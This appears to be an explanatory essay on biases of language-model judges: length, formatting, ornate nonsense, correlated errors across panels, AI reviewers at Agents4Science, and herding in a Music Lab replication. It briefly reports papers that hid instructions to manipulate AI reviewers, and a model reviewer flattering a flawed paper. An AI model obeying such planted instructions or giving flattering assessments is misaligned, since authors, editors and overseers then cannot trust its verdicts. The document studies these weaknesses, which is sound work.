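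Still, the scores give a rough idea of how a mixed population would vote. If a forum's voters ran on these five models in equal numbers, and a tie counted as half a vote for each answer, the longer answers would get 59% of the votes with the plain prompt and 67% with the combined prompt. The lead would probably be smaller on a real forum, because voters there rarely compare two answers to the same question side by side.

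### Correcting votes for length

According to Soumik, Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates in 2024 as a correction to apply after the judging. Corrections of this kind estimate how a judge would have voted if both texts had been equally long. A simple version treats the odds of winning as a product:

odds that X beats Y = Q × Rᵈ

Here d is how much longer X is, in hundreds of words. Each extra hundred words multiplies the odds by R, and Q is the odds at equal length, which the correction is meant to estimate.

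Suppose one writer's posts are 200 words longer than other writers' posts and win 75% of comparisons, or odds of 3 to 1. Suppose adding 100 words of filler to a text makes it win 60% of comparisons against the original, so R is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. The extra 200 words then account for a factor of 1.5² = 2.25 in the odds. Dividing 3 by 2.25 leaves odds of 1.33 to 1, or a win rate of 57%. Judges still prefer this writer's posts after this correction, but most of the original lead came from length.

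R is hard to estimate without padded pairs. The analyst must then use ordinary comparisons, where longer texts often win because they contain more. Suppose each extra hundred words multiplies the odds by 1.7 in those comparisons. The factor for 200 words is then 2.89, and the corrected odds are 1.04 to 1, or 51%. If the writer's extra 200 words were the evidence for each post's claim, the correction removes nearly all the credit for that evidence by treating it as padding.

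In Soumik's truncated pairs, which are the extreme case, the full answer is always about 300 words longer and always better, so the effect of length can't be separated from that of completeness. If an analyst estimated R from these pairs alone, the length factor would account for the full answer's entire lead, and the corrected win rate would be 50%. Adding a missing step to an answer takes words, so correcting to equal length sometimes means comparing with an answer that couldn't exist.

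Padded pairs avoid this problem, but each judge needs its own set. With ties split evenly, Llama chose the longer answer 72% of the time and Claude 44% of the time. A single R for both would undercorrect Llama's votes and penalise long posts that Claude had not favoured. A correction also changes selection only if the feed or the training pipeline uses the corrected votes, not if it appears only in a later analysis.

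### Formatting and ornate nonsense

Soumik found a stronger bias toward formatting than toward length. Each judge compared answers with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type, with each pair shown in both orders. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini Pro, +0.72 for Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

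Two people, one of them Soumik, judged 30 of these pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, every model judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The human figure comes from only 60 verdicts and could easily be ten points off, but an error of that size wouldn't explain the gap between the people and the models that chose markdown most often.

The preference for markdown depended heavily on the subject. Gemini Pro and Claude scored +1.00 for markdown in answers about mathematics and reasoning, where headings and lists may help. In creative writing, Gemini Pro scored +0.25, Claude 0.00 and GPT-4o −0.45. The judges seem to take genre into account when they vote.

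Different features may raise a model's rating of fiction. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether literary prose has to make sense to score well with OpenAI's models. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star, describes how he began with a few plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from set categories, such as bodily references, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. The most extreme versions were almost meaningless, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Heilig repeatedly asked the models to rate the versions out of 10 for literary quality.

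The models, which ranged from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated the nonsense higher, including when their reasoning features were switched on. AFP gives no scores, so we can't tell whether the increase was a quirk, such as a rise from 5 to 6, or alarming, such as a rise from 3 to 9. We also can't tell whether the scores kept rising as the text lost meaning or peaked at a version that was ornate but still intelligible.

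Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument's text could change a model's verdict on it. This test is closer to voting on a forum. But the verdict could shift either way, so an author could not rely on adding nonsense to gain votes.

These ratings fit Heilig's earlier conclusion that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 to write prose that other language models rate highly, since a model trained to score well with such judges would learn to write this way. But they don't establish it. Models may have picked up the same preference from human writing about literature, or from human raters who were impressed by difficult words. Heilig also reports that the effect persisted across model versions, but successive models from one company share much of their data and training methods, and could keep a preference for that reason alone. To show that model judges caused it, researchers would need to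 compare two copies of a model, trained in the same way except that language models graded only one of them.

The AFP report includes no comment from OpenAI. After publishing a similar experiment in August 2025, Heilig noticed that GPT had started calling some of the test phrases a "literary experiment". This suggested that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them, but the published phrases could also have reached a later model through its training data.

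Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, told AFP that people might not be very different. This is a fair objection, and only human ratings of the same sentences could answer it. Shevlin still thought the effect left processes with little human oversight open to exploitation, such as academic journals' use of language models to review submissions.

*What is Good?* (2026) offers one possible reason for the high marks. It analyzes 30 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) in which a model assessed the quality of writing. The model gave news writing only 6 out of 10, although it considered it clear and accurate, and gave literary writing that took risks 9 or 10. Its praise included words like "masterful", "evocative" and "controlled". The study concludes that the model gives more weight to signs of intention than to correctness.

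A judge with that standard would have trouble with Heilig's sentences, because strange wording like "eschaton pooling" looks more deliberate than "It was raining". A judge that rewards deliberate choices may not check whether they make sense together. Thirty traces from one model are weak evidence for this, and a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its score.

Perhaps surprisingly, reasoning did not help. In *What is Good?*, the reasoning traces behind wrong classifications were 25% longer than the others. Soumik found that step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% on 200 pairs in which the worse answer had superficial attractions, but in those pairs one answer was better. When the standard itself is wrong, a model that reasons for longer may only apply it more thoroughly.

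### Three senses of novelty

Heilig's extreme sentences are new in the sense that nobody is likely to have written them before, but "novel" can mean at least three things when a model votes on a text. The text may be labeled as new, its wording may be statistically surprising, or its idea may be original compared with what others had already published.

Labels are the easiest of these for an author to add, since any post can begin with "a novel method". *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports attribution bias in how both people and language models evaluate literary style, with 14 models compared. If a note about who wrote a passage can change how a model judges its style, a note that the passage is new might do so too. This is only an analogy, because "written by a person" and "new" are different claims. The effect of novelty labels would be easy to test directly by giving judges the same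 text with the label "new", with the label "established" and with no label, then comparing the votes.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story by a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and one by a non-reasoning model (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). The judge preferred the reasoning models' stories, which had more surprising wording. Their perplexity was higher in all 60 pairs, as measured with Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models used for judging. GPT-5's stories averaged 16.3 and GPT-4o's 9.5, while DeepSeek-R1's averaged 8.9 and DeepSeek-V3's 5.1. This result does not fit the perplexity explanation of self-preference, which suggests that judges simply like familiar text.

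The two groups of stories averaged 536 and 532 words, so length can't explain the preference. The surprise didn't come from a richer vocabulary either, because the reasoning models' stories were slightly more repetitive in their choice of words. Their sentences were shorter, averaging about 12 words against 16 in the other group.

This is good evidence against a universal preference for familiar text, but it doesn't show that the judge preferred stories because they were surprising. GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o, and its stories may have been better in ways that also made them harder to predict. Testing the effect of surprise alone would require varying the wording of one story while keeping its plot and characters the same.

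Unlike length or ornate style, originality depends on what was already known when the text was published. If the same post were published once before an idea was widely known and again five years later, only the earlier post would be original. A judge that sees only the text must give both posts the same mark, so it can reward only the appearance of originality. A model's training covers a lot of earlier work, but anything published after that will look new to it unless it searches.

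Judges also differ in how far they lower their scores when they lack the context needed to judge. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 models score answers to questions about images, using a ten-point scale. They then replaced the image with a black rectangle, deleted the question and asked for a score again. A sensible judge should lower its score sharply, since it has nothing to check the answer against. Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell by 99% of the greatest possible drop and Claude Opus 4.5's by 92%, but GPT-5.1's fell by only 20%. At those rates, an answer that had scored 9 would fall to about 1.1 with Gemini 3 Pro and to 7.4 with GPT-5.1.

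GPT-5.1's scores fell to the minimum when the researchers substituted an unrelated question, but it scored plausible answers generously when the question was missing. Such a judge might well accept a claim of originality that it could not check. This is indirect evidence at best, because the task is very different from judging research or literature. A proper test would give judges research ideas whose dates are known, both with and without access to the earlier literature, and compare their votes with those of specialists in the field.

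When agents copy posts, they pass on padding but not originality, because a copy of an original idea isn't original. Suppose half the posts on a forum contain original ideas and win three votes for every two the others get. Selection alone would raise the original share from 50% to 60%. But if agents reproduce the posts' ideas, none of the copies is original, and the share falls to zero. In the Price equation, the selection term is +0.1 and the transmission term is −0.6. Agents can copy a winning post's label and style directly, but votes for originality can increase it only if agents imitate the habit of looking for new ideas.

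### Are familiar and strange text rivals?

A preference for familiar text can coexist with high marks for strange, ornate text if the effect of perplexity on a judge's marks depends on what the judge is reading and what question it is answering. The short stories are evidence that it does, and so are the search results discussed earlier, where the direction of the bias changed with the retriever's training.

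Both findings could be true for several reasons. A model's preference may depend on what it is asked, so the same model might prefer a predictable description when recommending a product and look for risk-taking when judging literary quality. Another possibility is that a sentence about voids, humming lights and whispered prayers is hard to predict word by word but belongs to a type of "literary" prose that models know very well. A judge might also like moderate surprise and dislike text that is very predictable or very surprising.

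To find out, an experimenter would need to separate ornament from sense. Heilig's most extreme versions differ from the plain original in both respects at once. Suppose a judge gave these invented marks to four versions of a passage:

| | Makes sense | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Plain words | 5 | 2 |
| Ornate words | 8 | 6 |

Here ornate nonsense beats plain sense by 6 to 5, the kind of result Heilig reports. This judge takes off two or three marks for nonsense but adds three or four for ornament. A judge that could not tell nonsense from sense would give the same mark across each row. Clearer criteria might be enough to correct the judge in the table, but they would do little for one that could not tell the difference.

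Descriptions of a single object, such as a kettle, would make good test material because the experimenter could ask both "which is better written?" and "which would you recommend?" about the same texts. All four versions should be the same length, to rule out verbosity bias. Each cell of the table should contain some passages with low perplexity and some with high. If familiarity drives the votes, the more predictable passages should win within every cell and for both questions. If the votes depend on the question, the preference should reverse between the two questions. Models from several developers should vote, in case the preference is specific to GPT. Human readers should rate the same passages without knowing their origin, which would also answer Shevlin's objection.

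An experiment should also compare different instructions to the judge. *Frankentext* (2025), a study of stories stitched together from random fragments of text, gave its Claude judge unusually pointed criteria, including an instruction to penalise "polished, ornamental, or overly literary prose that feels mechanical or detached". If ornate nonsense lost its lead under that instruction, this would suggest that its high marks are a default that a prompt can change. But the same prompt also told the judge to prefer striking expression even when it is rough, fragmented or unusual, and Heilig's sentences are all of those, so an experimenter would have to test the two instructions separately. Some judges should get no criteria, only a feed containing the passages and the option to upvote, since agents usually vote that way on a forum.

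## Panels of models that score each other's work

The judges in the experiments so far voted alone, and their biases differed. GPT-4o, for instance, barely favoured markdown, while Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured it strongly. Pooling several models' votes may cancel out these differences. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that a panel of smaller models from different families did better than one large judge across six datasets. The panel was also less biased towards its members' own output and cost less than a seventh as much.

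But all five of Soumik's judges favoured markdown to some degree, so a panel of them would too. Pooling therefore helps less when the judges share more of their error.

### The Language Model Council

In *Language Model Council* (2024), Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had 20 models write, take and mark a test of emotional intelligence. Each model expanded five short scenarios into longer dilemmas, and all 20 then answered all 100 dilemmas in at most 250 words each. Every model marked the answers by comparing each one with a reference model's answer to the same dilemma. The reference model was Qwen1.5-32B. The judges saw each pair in both orders and did not see one another's votes.

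Twelve of the 20 models scored themselves higher than the council did. Llama 3 8B had the largest gap, at 21 points out of 100. But a model casts just one of the 20 votes on its own answers, so even this gap raised its council score by only about one point. When Zhao and colleagues removed the votes that models cast for themselves, the ranking barely changed.

The judges' position biases also partly cancelled out. Qwen1.5-32B chose whichever answer came first in 75.5% of pairs, while Qwen1.5-72B chose whichever came second in 72.7%. The council's majority gave the same verdict in both orders 75.3% of the time, compared with 49.2% for the average judge and 74.6% for Claude 3 Opus alone. But more judges favoured the first answer than the second, so the majority still chose whichever answer came first in 21.5% of pairs.

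Pooling did much less to weaken the link between length and score. For the average judge, the length of a model's answers accounted for 50% of the variation in scores. For the council, it accounted for 54% when every vote counted equally, 59% when the researchers averaged the verdicts on each pair, and 37% when they took the majority verdict. Most of this came from the four lowest-ranked models, whose answers averaged under 200 words. Those answers may have been worse as well as shorter, so these figures don't isolate verbosity bias. They do suggest that the council kept much of its members' tendency to score short answers lower.

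Adding more judges also could not fix a flaw in the design. Every comparison was with a Qwen model, and a larger Qwen model, Qwen1.5-110B, unexpectedly came first, ahead of GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues suspect that using the smaller Qwen model as the reference gave the larger one an advantage.

The council's ranking of nine of the models had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from a study of 102 people, although one judge, DBRX, did about as well alone. On single comparisons, people agreed with one another only 51.9% of the time and with the council's majority 54.2% of the time. The rankings must therefore match because each averages many noisy choices. In simulations with smaller councils, adding another judge made little difference once there were around nine.

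### Why a hundred votes can count as three

Extra judges add little when their errors are correlated. Suppose n judges score a text, each judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation r. The variance of the total error is nσ² from the individual judges plus n(n − 1)rσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the panel's average:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

With m independent judges, the variance would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

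m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes its formula for the number of effective votes from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. At r = 0.3, 10 judges count as 2.7 effective votes, 100 count as about 3.3, and no number of judges can count as more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.33.

The formula describes how much a panel's average scatters. To see what happens to bias, it helps to split a judge's score into parts:

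score = quality + shared bias + the judge's own bias + noise

Averaging shrinks the last two parts because they differ from judge to judge. It leaves the shared bias unchanged, however many judges there are, because that bias is the same in every score. Partly shared biases fall in between. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a panel of 12 judges whose biases correlate at 0.9. The panel reduces bias only as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while its noise falls to 29% of one judge's. Asking this panel the same question twice would therefore show that it is far steadier than a single judge, although it is almost as biased.

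A panel removes random errors and preferences that vary between its members, including most self-preference, provided no one model has a large share of the votes. It does not remove the preferences and mistakes its members share, or any fault in the question they all answer.

Majority voting can make a shared bias worse. Suppose a padded text and a plain one are equally good, and each judge independently has a 60% chance of picking the padded one. A majority of nine judges would pick it 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 would pick it 98% of the time. A developer who keeps only the winner of each comparison as training data would therefore get more padding from a bigger panel.

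On a forum that counts votes, adding voters would leave the padded text's share of the vote at about 60%, but it would reduce drift. The voters' shared taste would then decide which text came out ahead, as the slight bias did in Tanaka's larger groups.

### How often models make the same mistakes

If models from different companies made unrelated mistakes, r would be close to zero and panels would work very well. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice questions. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

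Random picking is a fairly low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably choose the same ones. But Kim and colleagues also found that agreement was higher between models from the same company. More worryingly, it was higher between accurate models, even after controlling for company and design.

A judge model can inflate another model's score when the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60% correctly. Both are right on 55% of the questions, only the weaker model is right on 5%, and both are wrong on 15%. A judge that marks by its own beliefs will pass the 55% and any wrong answer that matches its own. If their answers match on a third of the questions both get wrong, that adds 5 points and the weaker model scores 60%, which equals its true accuracy. If they match on 60%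 of those questions, that adds 9 points and the weaker model scores 64%. Kim and colleagues found this inflation for models less accurate than the judge, especially those related to it. Models more accurate than the judge lost marks because the judge failed their correct answers whenever its own answer was wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers measured the similarity of two models separately, on multiple-choice versions of the questions:

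similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. Models more similar to the judge tended to receive higher scores even after controlling for their accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama answered 51% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

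Much of this apparent favouritism may come from the mechanism in the worked example, since similar models share more mistakes. Even without favouritism, a forum post that repeats a misconception common among models could win votes from agents of every family.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, even among models from different developers. They warned that this could undermine juries of models, and later measurements support much of that warning.

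Kohli had nine models from seven families classify the logical relation between 1,000 pairs of sentences, each of which 100 people had labelled. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the nine were unanimous, they disagreed with the human majority 9.1% of the time. Some of these disagreements are surely not errors, because people also disagreed about many of the pairs. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

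In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer judges on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for how hard each pair was for weaker models barely changed the correlations among the strong models.

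In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online products were equivalent to 2.6 independent judges. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and that a market of ten such agents did no better than a single agent.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
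|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model (*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*) | 10 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Product-label judges (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
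| Six leading models and five small ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. High correlation also does not always indicate shared bias. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

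In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) measured how well the spread of answers from a panel of models matched the spread among people. On three tasks, 32 models together matched it about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen human labels. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

### Does mixing model families help?

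Whether mixing model families on a panel helps depends on what the families disagree about. Mixing clearly helps with self-preference, as in the Language Model Council. *Who Judges Matters* found that changing the make-up of a four-family panel changed 18.5% of its pairwise verdicts relative to a balanced panel, so an unbalanced panel can seriously distort the results.

The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family are more likely to make the same factual mistakes. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family slightly reduced the number of effective votes, from 2.2 to 1.9.

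Mixing strong and weak models seems to work better than mixing models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.07 between a leading model and a small one, compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, a panel of only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%, so greater independence doesn't always make up for less accurate judges. On a second dataset, about safe answers, the leading models were only slightly better than the small ones, and the mixed panel was the most accurate.

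Li and colleagues started with panels of the five and seven most accurate models and swapped out at most two members. They could always find a panel that was both more accurate and more diverse. The members they removed were strong judges that duplicated one another.

Whether a panel beats its best member also varies. The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its judges. In Kohli's study, the best judge matched the panel on one dataset and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. But identifying the best judge requires already having the right answers, so a panel is a reasonable choice for anyone who doesn't have them.

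A panel's agreement can be mistaken for proof. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew small sets of comparisons and tested whether one set of answers was significantly better than another. In up to 28% of the draws, the difference was significant only if the test treated every judge's vote as independent. The Language Model Council's results may also depend on this assumption. Its rankings separated 90.5% of pairs of models when every vote counted separately, but 73.7%, the same as its best single judge, when each comparison produced one majority verdict.

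### Agents4Science: AI authors and AI reviewers

Agents4Science was an online conference in October 2025 whose papers had to have an AI system as lead author. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), who include the organisers, describe the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. The conference received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of 4.0 or more went to human experts, who did not see the models' reviews. The organisers then accepted 48 papers, or 19% of the complete submissions. (Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* counts 314 submissions in all.)

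The reviewers had the same instructions but very different standards:

| Reviewer | Average score, 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

These gaps may have survived because of how the organisers prepared the reviewers. The organisers refined the instructions on papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, to raise the correlation between the models' scores and human scores. Correlation does not measure severity, so a reviewer that scores every paper exactly two points above the human score still has a perfect correlation.

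All three models scored every paper, so a constant difference in severity between them could not favour one paper over another, but it did affect how many papers passed. The average paper scored 3.2 across the three models, under the cutoff of 4.0, but would have passed if Gemini had been the only reviewer. On a forum, where different agents vote on each post, severity would also affect the ranking, since a post could do badly just because strict agents saw it first.

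The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.48. The formula for effective votes needs the correlation of the reviewers' errors, which nobody can calculate without knowing how good the papers were. Using the correlation of scores instead would give 1.5 effective votes for the three reviewers, but this would be a mistake because reviewers can agree without sharing errors. Three perfect reviewers, for example, would agree completely and make no errors.

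The human scores only partly fill this gap. Experts read only papers that the models had rated highly, and some of those ratings will have been high by chance. No expert read the 174 papers below the cutoff, so we can't tell how much good work the panel rejected. Among the 79 papers the experts did read, Gemini's scores were much further from the experts' scores than the other models' were. Bianchi and colleagues also found flattery, mostly from Gemini, which called one paper "technically flawless". The human reviewer of that paper suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the good results.

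The organisers also ran checks that didn't depend on the panel. One program searched the web for every reference and found no suspect ones in only 111 of the 253 papers. A missing match doesn't prove that a reference is invented, but the search's errors have little to do with language models' preferences, so it is more useful than a fourth reviewer of the same sort. Another program found two papers with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the reviewers, which could have worked on all three at once.

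Individual AI reviewers have since improved. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of papers from Nature journals for correctness, importance and evidence. A reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Better reviews make a panel more accurate, but Hossain and colleagues' results suggest they don't make its members more independent.

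### Finding a bias that every judge shares

When all the judges prefer a post, their votes alone can't show whether they are rewarding its length or its accuracy. *VoirDire* (2026) proves a version of this result and proposes editing texts so that only a superficial feature changes, then checking which part of the panel's agreement changes with it. Soumik's padded pairs are edits of this kind. *VoirDire* uses such edits to choose weights for the judges, which reduced the error in scores by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of pooling. *CARE* (2026) tries to infer hidden influences such as verbosity from the pattern of scores, which takes fewer resources but depends on assumptions about what those influences look like.

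A constant error is easier to correct. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models graded diagnoses consistently more strictly than panels of doctors did. The models agreed closely with one another, so comparing their grades would not have revealed the error. The researchers used 300 scores from the doctors to adjust the models' grades.

Choosing better judges can also reduce bias that adding more judges can't. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless filler to answers and measured the resulting verbosity bias, which was 0.55 for a very small Qwen model and about 0.13 for MiniMax, a much stronger judge. Someone who runs a review panel can choose its judges, but on an open forum the judges are whichever agents turn up, and the mix of models depends on what their owners run.

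## What happens when models can see earlier votes: a song experiment

Judges on a panel usually score a text without seeing one another's votes. On a forum, an agent can often see how many votes a post already has, so one voter's mistake may influence the next voter's decision. Herding means voting for what already has votes, against one's own independent judgment. To measure it, researchers need to know how the same voters would have voted if they couldn't see the counts. Twenty years ago, three researchers at Columbia University found a practical way to do this with people.

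### The Music Lab and recommender systems

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe the Music Lab, a website where visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. It had 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers. In each of two experiments, the site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine separate "worlds". Visitors to the independent world saw only the names of the songs and bands. Visitors to the eight influence worlds also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

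A song's intrinsic appeal is its share of the votes (here, downloads) in the independent world, where voters can't see one another's votes. Differences among the eight influence worlds show the role of luck, because all eight started with the same songs, similar visitors and no downloads.

Downloads were more unequal in every influence world than in the independent one, and the popular songs varied from world to world. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs by number of downloads, than in the first, which arranged them randomly in a grid. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

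Visible counts can also make a false ranking become accurate. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a 2008 follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts showed participants the songs' true popularity in reverse. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although songs with high intrinsic appeal eventually recovered.

A feedback loop can narrow people's choices even if nobody is swayed by popularity. Recommender systems, which use past choices to pick items for each user, can create such a loop. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. When a system learned from the users' choices only once, those choices became slightly more alike, but the effect soon faded. When it retrained in every round on choices it had influenced, the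 users' choices became more alike than they would have with ideal recommendations, with no matching gain for the users.

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) ran three recommenders for 20 rounds on a million film ratings, adding the simulated users' new choices to the data each round. The average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the systems recommended a shrinking share of the catalogue. In both simulations, users were simply more likely to take items near the top of the list. A language model that can see vote counts may also change its opinion of the item.

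### The version with language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the Music Lab experiment with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs with the music program Suno, so that the models were less likely to have encountered the songs or their reputations in training. The models got only the titles and the lyrics, which averaged 154 words. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres, so the voters' preferences differed somewhat.

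Every model supplied all the voters for 17 worlds of its own:

| Condition | Worlds | Agents in each | Vote counts | Order of titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Hidden | Random |
| Counts shown | 8 | 720 | Visible | Random |
| Counts shown and sorted | 8 | 720 | Visible | Most votes first |

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. The agents took turns. Each one saw the 48 titles, chose exactly four, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each song. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent's turn. In the influence worlds, agents saw the counts both when choosing titles and when making recommendations.

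Popularity can therefore help a song twice. Suppose a high count doubles the chance that an agent picks a song's title, and raises the chance that the agent then votes yes from 50% to 75%. The song then gets 2 × 1.5 = 3 times as many votes on average, and each new vote raises the count that the next agent sees. A song whose title no agent picks can't get any votes, however good its lyrics are.

### Measuring divergence, unpredictability and self-correction

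Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each influence world departed from the independent world with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of shares:

divergence = sum over all songs of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is a song's share of the recommendations in the influence world, and q is its share in the independent world. The divergence is zero when all the shares match. This example has three songs and two influence worlds:

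| Song | Independent world | Influence world 1 | Influence world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 10% |

In world 1, the terms for A, B and C are −0.18, 0.59 and −0.07, so the divergence is 0.34. In world 2, where the favourite merely extended its lead, it is only 0.09. (The researchers also added half a vote to every song, because a song with no votes in the independent world would make the divergence infinite.)

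Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between pairs of influence worlds. Between worlds 1 and 2, the shares of the three songs differ by 50, 50 and 0 percentage points, an average of 33. Divergence can be high when unpredictability is low. If every influence world had turned out like world 1, unpredictability would be zero, but divergence would still be 0.34, because the voters in every world would have promoted a song they liked less when judging alone.

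To test for self-correction, Hashemi and colleagues split each influence world's votes into an earlier and a later half, ranked the songs using only the votes cast in each half, and compared both rankings with the independent ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means that two orders are identical, and −1 means that they are reversed. If the independent order of three songs is A, B, C and the earlier votes rank them B, A, C, the correlation is 0.5. If the later votes rank them A, B, C, the correlation rises to 1, which means the world is correcting itself.

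None of these metrics measures how good the winning songs were. The baseline is the model's preferences when it can't see votes, and these may include the biases towards length, ornament or familiar wording found in other experiments. The baseline also depends on titles, because an agent in the independent world reads lyrics only if it liked the title.

### How much the models herded

All 13 models diverged significantly from their independent judgments once they could see counts. Their average divergence was about nine times that of humans in the Music Lab when counts were shown, and about four times when the songs were also sorted by count.

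The gap narrowed because sorting affected people more than models. Sorting raised the models' divergence by about 65% (Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the one exception), while human divergence nearly quadrupled, judging by the rounded ratios. People in the Music Lab tended to choose songs near the top of a list even when the order was random. Most models did not, although Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed a modest tendency to do so.

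The outcomes also varied widely between worlds. When songs were sorted by count, a song's share of the recommendations differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds of the same model. This is more than the average song's share (2.1%, with 48 songs). Between random halves of the independent world, the difference was only 0.3 points.

Reasoning models herded less than the others. When counts were shown, the eight non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as the five reasoning models; when songs were sorted, they diverged 3.2 times as far. The non-reasoning models were also nearly twice as unpredictable. In the sorted condition, GPT-5 diverged about as far as people did, and GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

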